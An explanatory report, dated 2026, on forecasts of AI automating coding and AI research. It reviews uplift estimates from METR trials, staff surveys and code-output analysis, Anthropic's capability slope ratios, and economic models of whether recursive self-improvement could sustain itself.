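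In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate how capable an AC must be, which the forecasters had previously estimated from time horizons alone. One uses the leading AI company's revenue. The forecasters prefer the other, which uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. Coding uplift is narrower than labour uplift.

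Their simplest version assumes that (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so subtracting one leaves only AI's contribution. Then

time to the AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at the AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

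| Date | Uplift − 1 | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2 |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3 |
| June 2027 | 4 | 5 |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9 |
| April 2028 | 16 | 17 |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20 (AC) |

The date of the AC depends more on the starting uplift than on the uplift required. Requiring an uplift of 32, the full model's median, delays the AC by less than four months. Starting from 1.5 instead of 2 adds one doubling, or five months. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo took as something like a lower bound for the current uplift based on a METR study, would put the AC in spring 2030. Starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, would put it in September 2027.

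The five-month doubling time rests on thin evidence. Anthropic's surveys suggested that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means AI's contribution doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The forecasters point out that if employees always exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor, the doubling time isn't affected. The starting value would still be distorted, though. The surveys also differed in that the earlier figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean.

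A reader of the August update objected that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without people. If humans still do one indispensable task in twenty, coding might go 20 times as fast but would stop without them. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI eventually learns every coding task, so the extrapolation can estimate when full automation will arrive but isn't evidence that it will.

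A twentyfold uplift in coding would also speed up overall progress by much less than twentyfold. Even if AI sped up all other research labour as much as coding, Redwood Research's formula would give a software multiplier of about 5 and an overall multiplier of about 4, though the formula is meant for smaller speed-ups.

The revenue method combines the observation that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI with an estimate of how much revenue a company would have when it first built an AC. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The methods aren't fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs and the same model processes them. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admitted that they could have been subconsciously biased and that Lifland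 had seen the simple model's output before he set his inputs for uplift.

The August medians for the AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and a 10% chance of none before October 2070. For these dates, all three assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention to slow them down.

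Two other changes affected the rate. The model had assumed that current progress was no faster than it would have been without AI, so the two baselines gave the same number. The AI Futures Project dropped this assumption because AI was now noticeably speeding up progress. It also added to the model the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

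### Progress as a percentage of a scenario's pace

The forecasters also use a different kind of multiple, which compares actual progress with the progress described in *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and estimated that actual progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. With more data, the estimate rose to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August.

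A figure of 75% is relative to a scenario in which progress speeds up, so AI could be improving faster than it did in 2024 and still be behind the scenario.

To convert such a percentage into a date, the forecasters stretch the scenario from its starting point at 2025.25, or the beginning of April 2025:

new date = 2025.25 + (date in the scenario − 2025.25) ÷ pace

They place full coding automation at the start of 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year.

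| Pace relative to *AI 2027* | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |

The method does not support dates this precise. The scenario's superhuman coder actually arrives in March 2027. Using that month with a 65% pace gives spring 2028, consistent with the April update's statement that this pace leads to an AC in 2028.

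The percentage also depends on how the forecasters combine different kinds of predictions. In February they averaged by category and got between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but according to a footnote to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 7 of the 15 were about compute, and the forecasters didn't want compute to dominate. One category measures public awareness of AI, where the scenario was furthest off. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of its authors granted that they perhaps should have left this category out, since public awareness doesn't affect the pace of AI progress. Without it, the estimated pace would be higher and the dates earlier.

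A more serious problem is that the stretching slows every part of the scenario by the same factor. The grading covers a period when AI contributed little to research, but the later part of the scenario depends on how much AI contributes. The 75% figure will be too high for 2027 if this feedback is weaker than *AI 2027* assumed, and too low if it is stronger. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had concluded from METR's estimate for Anthropic that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

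### Slower growth in compute

All of these forecasts allow for a rate below one if the growth of compute slows. In a podcast recorded in 2025, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI discussed how long the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fivefold a year. Some of that growth came from longer training runs, but runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely because a company that trains for many months releases its product late and with outdated methods. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 2.5-fold to threefold a year.

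Larger data centres also take longer to build, and investors decide how much to commit based on what AI already earns. Edelman's rule of thumb is that the next tenfold expansion takes one year, the one after that takes two, and so on. Growth would then slow from tenfold a year to about 3.2-fold and then 2.2-fold.

On a logarithmic scale, a slowdown from fivefold to 2.5-fold growth reduces compute's contribution to 57% of its old level. If compute supplied half of progress and software kept its pace, the overall rate would fall to about 0.8 times its old level. Software would probably slow too, because experiments need chips. In Kwa's model, compute growth drops to twofold a year in 2030 and human labour growth drops to 10%. With exponents from the middle of his ranges and no further automation, software progress would eventually settle at about 60% of the pace that the earlier growth could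 sustain. AI would have to make up that loss before progress could measurably accelerate.

Lifland and Kokotajlo made a similar correction to their grading of *AI 2027*. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they also accounted for the slower growth they expected in compute and staff, those dates moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

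In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave another reason to expect a slowdown. Companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and he thought this explained the faster trend since 2024. They can't keep expanding it at that speed once it takes up most of their training compute, so he leaned towards a return to the older, slower trend. The data from early 2026 did not match his forecast, as he acknowledged in his April revision. In August Halstead added that the model's compute projections dated from December and that he now expected companies to spend more.

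In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, Greenblatt expected progress in 2026 to be decently faster than in 2025, partly because of a large increase in training compute. But he still expected compute growth to start slowing within about three years, as chip production or investment reached its limits, which would hold back progress. He gave full automation of AI research about a 26% chance by the end of 2028, up from around 15%, meaning that firing all the human researchers would slow the work by only about 5%. For a weaker milestone, at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, his probability was 30% and his median was early 2031.

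These numbers are Greenblatt's judgement and don't come from the AI Futures Model or Kwa's model. He raised them mainly because AI could now complete some software projects that would take a person months or years, provided it could easily check its own work. Much AI research isn't like that, because experiments are expensive and someone has to decide which are worth running. He found that AI's judgement was still often poor and was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. He also warned that his probabilities were unstable, since he had changed them moderately within a week.

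## 2025 to September 2026: the first measurements of a speed-up

Lifland and Kokotajlo's August forecast started from an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up programmers, and modest changes to that estimate moved the forecast dates by months or years. By then researchers had two ways to measure a speed-up. One is to measure how much faster people work with AI, by timing them or asking them. This estimates labour uplift, which differs from the pace at which a company's models improve. The other is to compare how steeply a capability index rises before and after a chosen date. This covers the whole pace of progress, but it often relies on very few models and can't show whether AI caused the change.

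### Timing developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-controlled measurement, which is also one of the oldest. In this randomized trial by METR, 16 programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. With early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

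The programmers chose the tasks before the coin flip, so longer code or more small changes couldn't be mistaken for higher productivity. Taking 19% longer is an uplift of 0.84, while the 20% saving they estimated would have been 1.25, so they overestimated AI's help by a factor of about 1.5. The slowdown itself is now mostly of historical interest. The tools are old, fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, and Becker and colleagues found that several likely causes were specific to mature projects with high standards.

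In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported that, over more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. The 95% intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

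METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial missed the developers and tasks that AI speeds up most. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial has become unreliable, largely because developers have come to depend on AI.

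METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes a cheaper method. An AI model read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff working with the coding tool Claude Code and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times the time the staff actually spent. But they cover only tasks that the staff chose to do with Claude Code, and they rely on an AI model's guess of how long the work would have taken without AI.

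### Asking people

Anthropic's published estimates of uplift come from asking its staff. According to Todd, researchers were asked in February 2026 how much more productive Claude Opus 4.6 made them, and their median estimate was 2 times and the mean 2.5 times. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report released with the model in April, Anthropic gave a geometric mean of about 4 times, compared with having no AI. Anthropic later described this survey as an informal, voluntary poll and warned that quick answers to such a question wouldn't be reliable.

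Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked about both the speed and the value of their work.

| Respondents | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers after METR's 2025 trial | Time needed with AI | 20% less (measured: 19% more) |
| Fewer than 20 Anthropic staff, February 2026 | Productivity with Claude Opus 4.6 | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
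| 130 Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | Geometric mean about 4 |
| 349 technical workers, February to April 2026 | Speed with AI | Median 3 |
| The same 349 workers | Value of their work with AI | Medians from 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording |

Self-reported speed-ups run high partly because people with AI take on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, so their speed increases more than the value of their work. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard that a researcher can now build quickly but that adds little to the project.

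Even the answers about value are probably too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group, although they may have overcorrected or done different kinds of work. The sample may also over-represent enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

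The survey included one check on whether people behave as if the gains were real. The median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is roughly consistent with a large benefit, but METR considers it weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the value of faster work.

The right discount for such answers is a matter of judgement. Todd reports that Greenblatt put the true uplift from Mythos Preview at about 1.6 instead of 4, and that the AI Futures Project had a similar estimate. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by a factor of 1.5, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true figure would be about 2.7, but different people using much better tools may misjudge by a different amount.

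Anthropic also ran surveys that may have erred in the opposite direction. For a risk report in February 2026, it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, identifies several problems with this survey. The lowest option was "<50% chance", so someone who thought replacement almost impossible had to give the same answer as someone who thought it 45% likely. The survey's title and introduction also stated that employees' answers would help decide whether stricter safeguards were needed.

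Five people chose a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up only with them. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use.

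METR also had a more basic objection, that a survey about replacing researchers would miss a speed-up that happened without replacing them. Progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people still chose the direction.

Anthropic asked a similar question about Mythos Preview in April. One of 18 participants thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic didn't discuss the question with participants this time, but it suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers.

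### Working backwards from code

In July Kwa estimated uplift from how much code people produce. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half of their time coding, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. In his simplest model,

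labour uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time once spent coding)

so the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This model assumes a fixed value for how easily code can replace other research work, such as reading or planning experiments, but the answer hardly changes if that assumption is wrong. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for output to rise eightfold. If code replaces other work easily, they would spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up in coding would be enough.

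| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up of coding itself | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The close agreement is partly luck, because in this model the elasticity matters least when output has grown about 7.4-fold. The result depends much more on the share of their time that researchers once spent coding. Kwa fixed this share at one half because that was roughly the median answer of the people he asked. With a share of one third, the same formula gives an uplift of exactly 2, and with one quarter, 1.7.

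The average line of code may also be less useful than before. If AI mainly speeds up unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines for the same result. In METR's first trial, ten developers produced an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks with AI as on tasks without it. Adjusting for the central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the estimated uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level between late 2025 and mid-2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period. He also thinks researchers may be writing code of little use, or spending more time coding because it has become more fun.

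His central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely. Any help with work other than coding would raise the figure. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The argument doesn't rely on people's reports of how productive they feel, but it still depends on an estimate of their code's value, and Anthropic has much better data on that than outsiders do.

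### From faster people to faster progress

Under Redwood Research's formula, an uplift of 2.5 raises the overall pace of progress by only about 40%, because experiments also need compute. Anthropic expected an even smaller effect. In the Mythos Preview card, it estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would require roughly ten times the uplift its staff had reported, or about 40. Redwood Research's formula gives 5.3.

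Anthropic didn't publish the calculation. If progress is a fixed power of labour uplift, and doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold uplift, then the reported fourfold uplift speeds up progress about 1.3-fold. The twofold uplift that staff had reported in February would speed it up about 1.14-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar estimate in a podcast that month, putting the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15% to 20%. A doubling of staff productivity is therefore consistent with the much smaller speed-up he described. But both figures come from inside Anthropic, and their agreement doesn't show that compute limits research as strongly as the company believes.

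### Comparing slopes

In the second kind of measurement, an analyst fits one straight line to the index scores of leading models up to a break date and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 2 is an overall multiplier of 2 relative to the earlier period. This method doesn't require an estimate of anyone's productivity.

Epoch AI made such a comparison for the industry in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. With data to December 2025, it found that the best ECI score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The slope ratio was therefore 1.9, with more than a year and a half of models after the break. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to September 1, 2026, found that the pace had held roughly steady, at 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI attributes the recent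 acceleration to reasoning models, so a slope ratio close to 2 isn't enough to show that AI is doing the research.

Anthropic first published slope ratios for its own models in the Mythos Preview card. Its index, AECI, combines hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks with data on about 300 models, many of them from other companies. Anthropic calculates the slopes using only those of its own models that set a new company record. It placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

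Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's earlier trend, but how far above is uncertain. Few benchmarks were hard enough to place it precisely, and Anthropic says that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could give its strengths more or less weight. Anthropic tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index for each past release using the data available at the time, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out.

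### Eight months in two

One public interpretation of the chart was that Mythos Preview represented more than eight months of progress in two. That figure comes from the steepest slope ratio. If the break is placed at Opus 4.6, released on February 5, the slope rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months later, and two months at 4.3 times the old pace is 8.6 months of progress.

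If the break is at Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. Four and a half months at the faster rate also equal a little over eight months of progress at the earlier rate. Both calculations give about the same amount of progress, but one covers more than twice as much time.

With the later break, the new slope depends on a single new model, so it is very sensitive to that model's release date. If Anthropic had announced the model one month later, the slope ratio would have been about 2.9, and two months later it would have been about 2.1. Todd read a slightly later version of the chart as showing six months of progress in two months, or in three if one allows another month for a full release, which lowers the multiple from three to two.

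Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement and was close to the old trend. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above this line. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, which put it five months ahead of the trend. That lead could be the start of a faster trend or a single jump, and one model isn't enough to tell which.

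The size of the jump also depends on which trend the model is compared with. According to Todd, outside analysts who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale found Mythos Preview roughly on the industry's trend. A reader pointed out that the converted scores used the same data as Anthropic's chart. One of Todd's explanations for the jump was that Anthropic had previously been behind the industry, in which case the model could be well above Anthropic's trend and still on the industry's.

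### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic decided in April that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its main reason for the decision was that the model didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers in daily use, especially senior ones. Anthropic also gave four reasons why the steeper slope didn't mean that AI had doubled the pace of progress.

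Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, who had made those advances without significant help from the AI of the time. This is the most direct evidence on causes, but Anthropic kept the technical details secret and shared more only with outside reviewers.

A second reason was that any AI help in building Mythos Preview must have come from older models, so the slope ratio couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute to research. This reason is sound, but it also means that a low ratio wouldn't have been reassuring, because a model's contribution appears only in its successors.

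The third reason was the estimate that a fourfold gain in productivity falls well short of doubling the pace of progress. Finally, when Anthropic checked early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview, it found that the contributions were smaller than reported. Some apparent discoveries by the model were competent work on a person's idea. Anthropic had mostly checked claims of success, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

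The cards for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 added little evidence on the slope. Opus 4.7 set no record, so it didn't affect the slope ratios. Opus 4.8 scored between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so Anthropic again left the ratios unchanged. A weakness of using only record-setting models is that after a large jump, weaker models can't lower the slope ratio, so it stays high until a better model arrives. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 hadn't crossed the threshold either, and said that its earlier analysis of Mythos Preview also covered this weaker model.

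Claude Opus 5 was closer to a real test, because its abilities in AI research were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic concluded that neither the AECI trend nor its internal measures of research speed appeared to show a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. It gave most weight to its experience using the model, which didn't seem close to replacing its researchers.

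## Summer 2026: whether the speed-up can sustain itself

After the pace of AI progress doubles, it will keep rising if each gain in AI contributes enough to the next one. Otherwise, it will level off or fall back. A single measurement of the pace may not distinguish these cases. A constant rate of 2 gives ten years of progress in five calendar years, while a rate that starts at 2 and doubles every year gives about 89.

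*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists first published in July 2026, defines acceleration as self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster while staff, chips and all other outside inputs stay constant. A company whose pace rises only because it buys more chips every year doesn't meet this definition.

### A chain of three links

In the economists' core model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. Multiplying the three gives the strength of the whole loop:

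loop strength = r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms)

Here r is the return to research from the earlier models, so the product already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Acceleration sustains itself if loop strength is above one.

Suppose loop strength is 0.5 and r is 1. When algorithms become four times as efficient, AI's help doubles research effort, but keeping up the old pace takes four times the effort. Progress therefore slows unless the company gets the other factor of two from more staff and chips.

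A loop this weak still speeds up software progress. If outside inputs keep growing steadily and loop strength stays constant, the core model implies that software eventually improves 1 ÷ (1 − loop strength) times as fast as it would without the loop. The multiplier is 2 at a strength of 0.5 and 10 at a strength of 0.9. This leaves out the extra help from models trained with more compute. A company could therefore sustain a doubled software pace for years with a loop only half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

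Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. These feedback loops add to the core one and could lift the total above the threshold even if the core loop alone fell short. The economists leave them out of their calculation, partly because they expect these loops to work more slowly.

Links can also weaken over time, turning an acceleration into what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two equally costly parts of training, the total cost can fall by at most half, and the acceleration would then stop. AI might also improve rapidly at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, but more slowly at the broader work that matters to the economy.

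### The first estimate of loop strength

The economists set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on the ECI, where scores have risen about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. With these values, loop strength reaches 1 when each ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach that threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

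The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't yet shown conclusively that AI sped engineers up. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview, each point added about 9% to productivity. Loop strength would then be about 0.56, and the loop would need to be 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself.

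Even 9% is probably too high. The staff's answers were likely exaggerated, and they were about people's productivity, which is only one part of research effort. They were also about Mythos Preview, which scored higher than Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own index, so the fourfold gain probably took more than 16 points.

But the threshold may also be too high. The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The economists cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements together. If research inputs still grew threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. Whether the loop falls short depends on which growth figure is right. Research inputs may also be growing faster than before, which would bring r back down. OpenAI reported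 in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on what the next point will add. Cunningham and colleagues think this contribution has been increasing. As evidence that AI is becoming more useful, they cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. In Anthropic's staff surveys, estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which also suggests a stronger recent effect. At the industry's pace of about 15 ECI points a year, that rise works out at 13% per point, close to the 15% threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, so the seven months covered more points.

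Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose". They consider the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model and don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Naam's wider gap

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale above. With steady growth in outside inputs, a loop of that strength would eventually make software progress only about 11% to 25% faster. Naam still expects AI to progress far faster than nearly any other technology.

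Naam's gap is several times as wide as the economists', but the same condition can produce both. The next table uses their values for r and the ECI and varies only how much AI has helped researchers over the 16 points. In the last three rows, labour counts for 0.55 of research effort, as in Redwood Research's formula. These calculations are new and don't reproduce Naam's derivation.

| Labour uplift over 16 ECI points | Gain in research effort per point | Loop strength | Increase needed to reach one | Eventual software pace relative to no loop |
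|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, counted as a gain in all research effort | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 times | 2.3 |
| 4, labour only | 5% | 0.31 | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| 2.5, labour only (Kwa's estimate) | 3% | 0.20 | 4.9 times | 1.3 |
| 1.6, labour only (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.6% | 0.11 | 9.5 times | 1.1 |

A gap of 5 to 10 times therefore corresponds to an uplift of about 2.5 to 1.6, and both uplift figures are serious estimates. Raising r to 2.1 would roughly halve the gaps, but the last three rows would still fall short of the threshold.

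Cunningham and colleagues describe another method, which doesn't depend on estimates of uplift. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by the value of improving AI relative to running more copies of it. Older studies imply that this relative value is 0.15 to 0.3. If running AI took a tenth of research spending, loop strength would again be 0.1 to 0.2, but the economists found no data on the actual share. By this method, the loop can't sustain itself until running AI takes at least half of the research budget. That is a long way off if the share is still small, but this could change quickly if the share keeps growing as it did at OpenAI.

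Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the rest of Naam's case. Naam argues that AI automates only short stretches of research in OpenAI's data, and that the rate of progress hasn't yet visibly accelerated. Naam also argues that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

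Acceleration could sustain itself even as progress gets harder, if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty. Naam expects that contribution to shrink with each gain in capability, while Cunningham and colleagues think it has been growing. The surveys support the second view, but they are weak evidence.

An experiment by METR supports Naam. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and its returns diminished much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that running more AI currently adds little to the loop. The agents' results come from a single run, and later models may keep finding improvements for longer.

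Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. His figure comes from current data, and people still do much of the research. It describes how far the loop is from sustaining itself today, but is little guide to how strong the loop would become if AI took over the remaining work.

### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI is making research more productive, the effect should eventually appear in what researchers find. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), an August note by Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks for signs that discovery has sped up since January 2026 in public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

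Reports of security flaws accelerated sharply. Those in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and METR counts 18 of the 39 as confirmed AI discoveries. Reports for Firefox rose from 210 to 342 over the same period. Microsoft's yearly rate rose about 2.5-fold, though only 1.3% of its 2026 reports mention AI. The increase was generally smaller for more severe flaws. One database recorded 45% more flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers had exploited. However, attackers can exploit a flaw months after it is reported.

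METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics, but it is hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to a large preprint server roughly doubled between January and July, but the number of papers doesn't measure their value. AI also helped solve two problems from well-known lists of open questions, and part of a third. Solutions to the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős increased too, but their dates are unreliable, and METR can't explain why the increase began in 2024.

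METR found no clear change in any of the seven series it collected on algorithms. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. In the NanoGPT competition, five AI contributions account for a fairly small share of the total improvement. METR finds this puzzling, because researchers had reported that AI could beat the best known results on several optimisation problems at trivial cost.

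Algorithms are the most relevant of the three fields to the loop, so this result is evidence against a strong loop. But it covers only public work, and AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries secret. METR also suggests that people may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than to improve algorithms, or that AI may be better at finding flaws. A large gain in one part of the work can also produce only a small gain overall. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of its Gemini model by 1%.

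The record may also soon be out of date. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that persistent effort uncovers many easy gains in AI research, as it does in the kind of mathematics where AI went from useless to excellent within a few years. But if the gains are mostly easy ones, the speed-up could end when they run out.

### The case for years of progress in months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that the feedback could compress years of progress into months or less. GovAI published the paper on September 28. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth are also authors, so the paper isn't independent of Forethought's earlier work.

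Chan and colleagues expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs. Better software would then enlarge this workforce. They also use a version of the slowed-company argument, with the same weakness.

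For the returns to research, r, they use values of 1.2 to 1.9, estimated from the history of three fields of AI. If r stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way, they calculate that the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half after full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The earlier rule for successive doublings shows how much this depends on r. If software efficiency starts by growing tenfold a year and r stays constant, the pace becomes ten times as fast after about ten months when r is 1.9, but after about 28 months when r is 1.2. By then, software has to become about 130 times as efficient in the first case and a million times as efficient in the second. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, where r declines as software improves, the pace rose far less.

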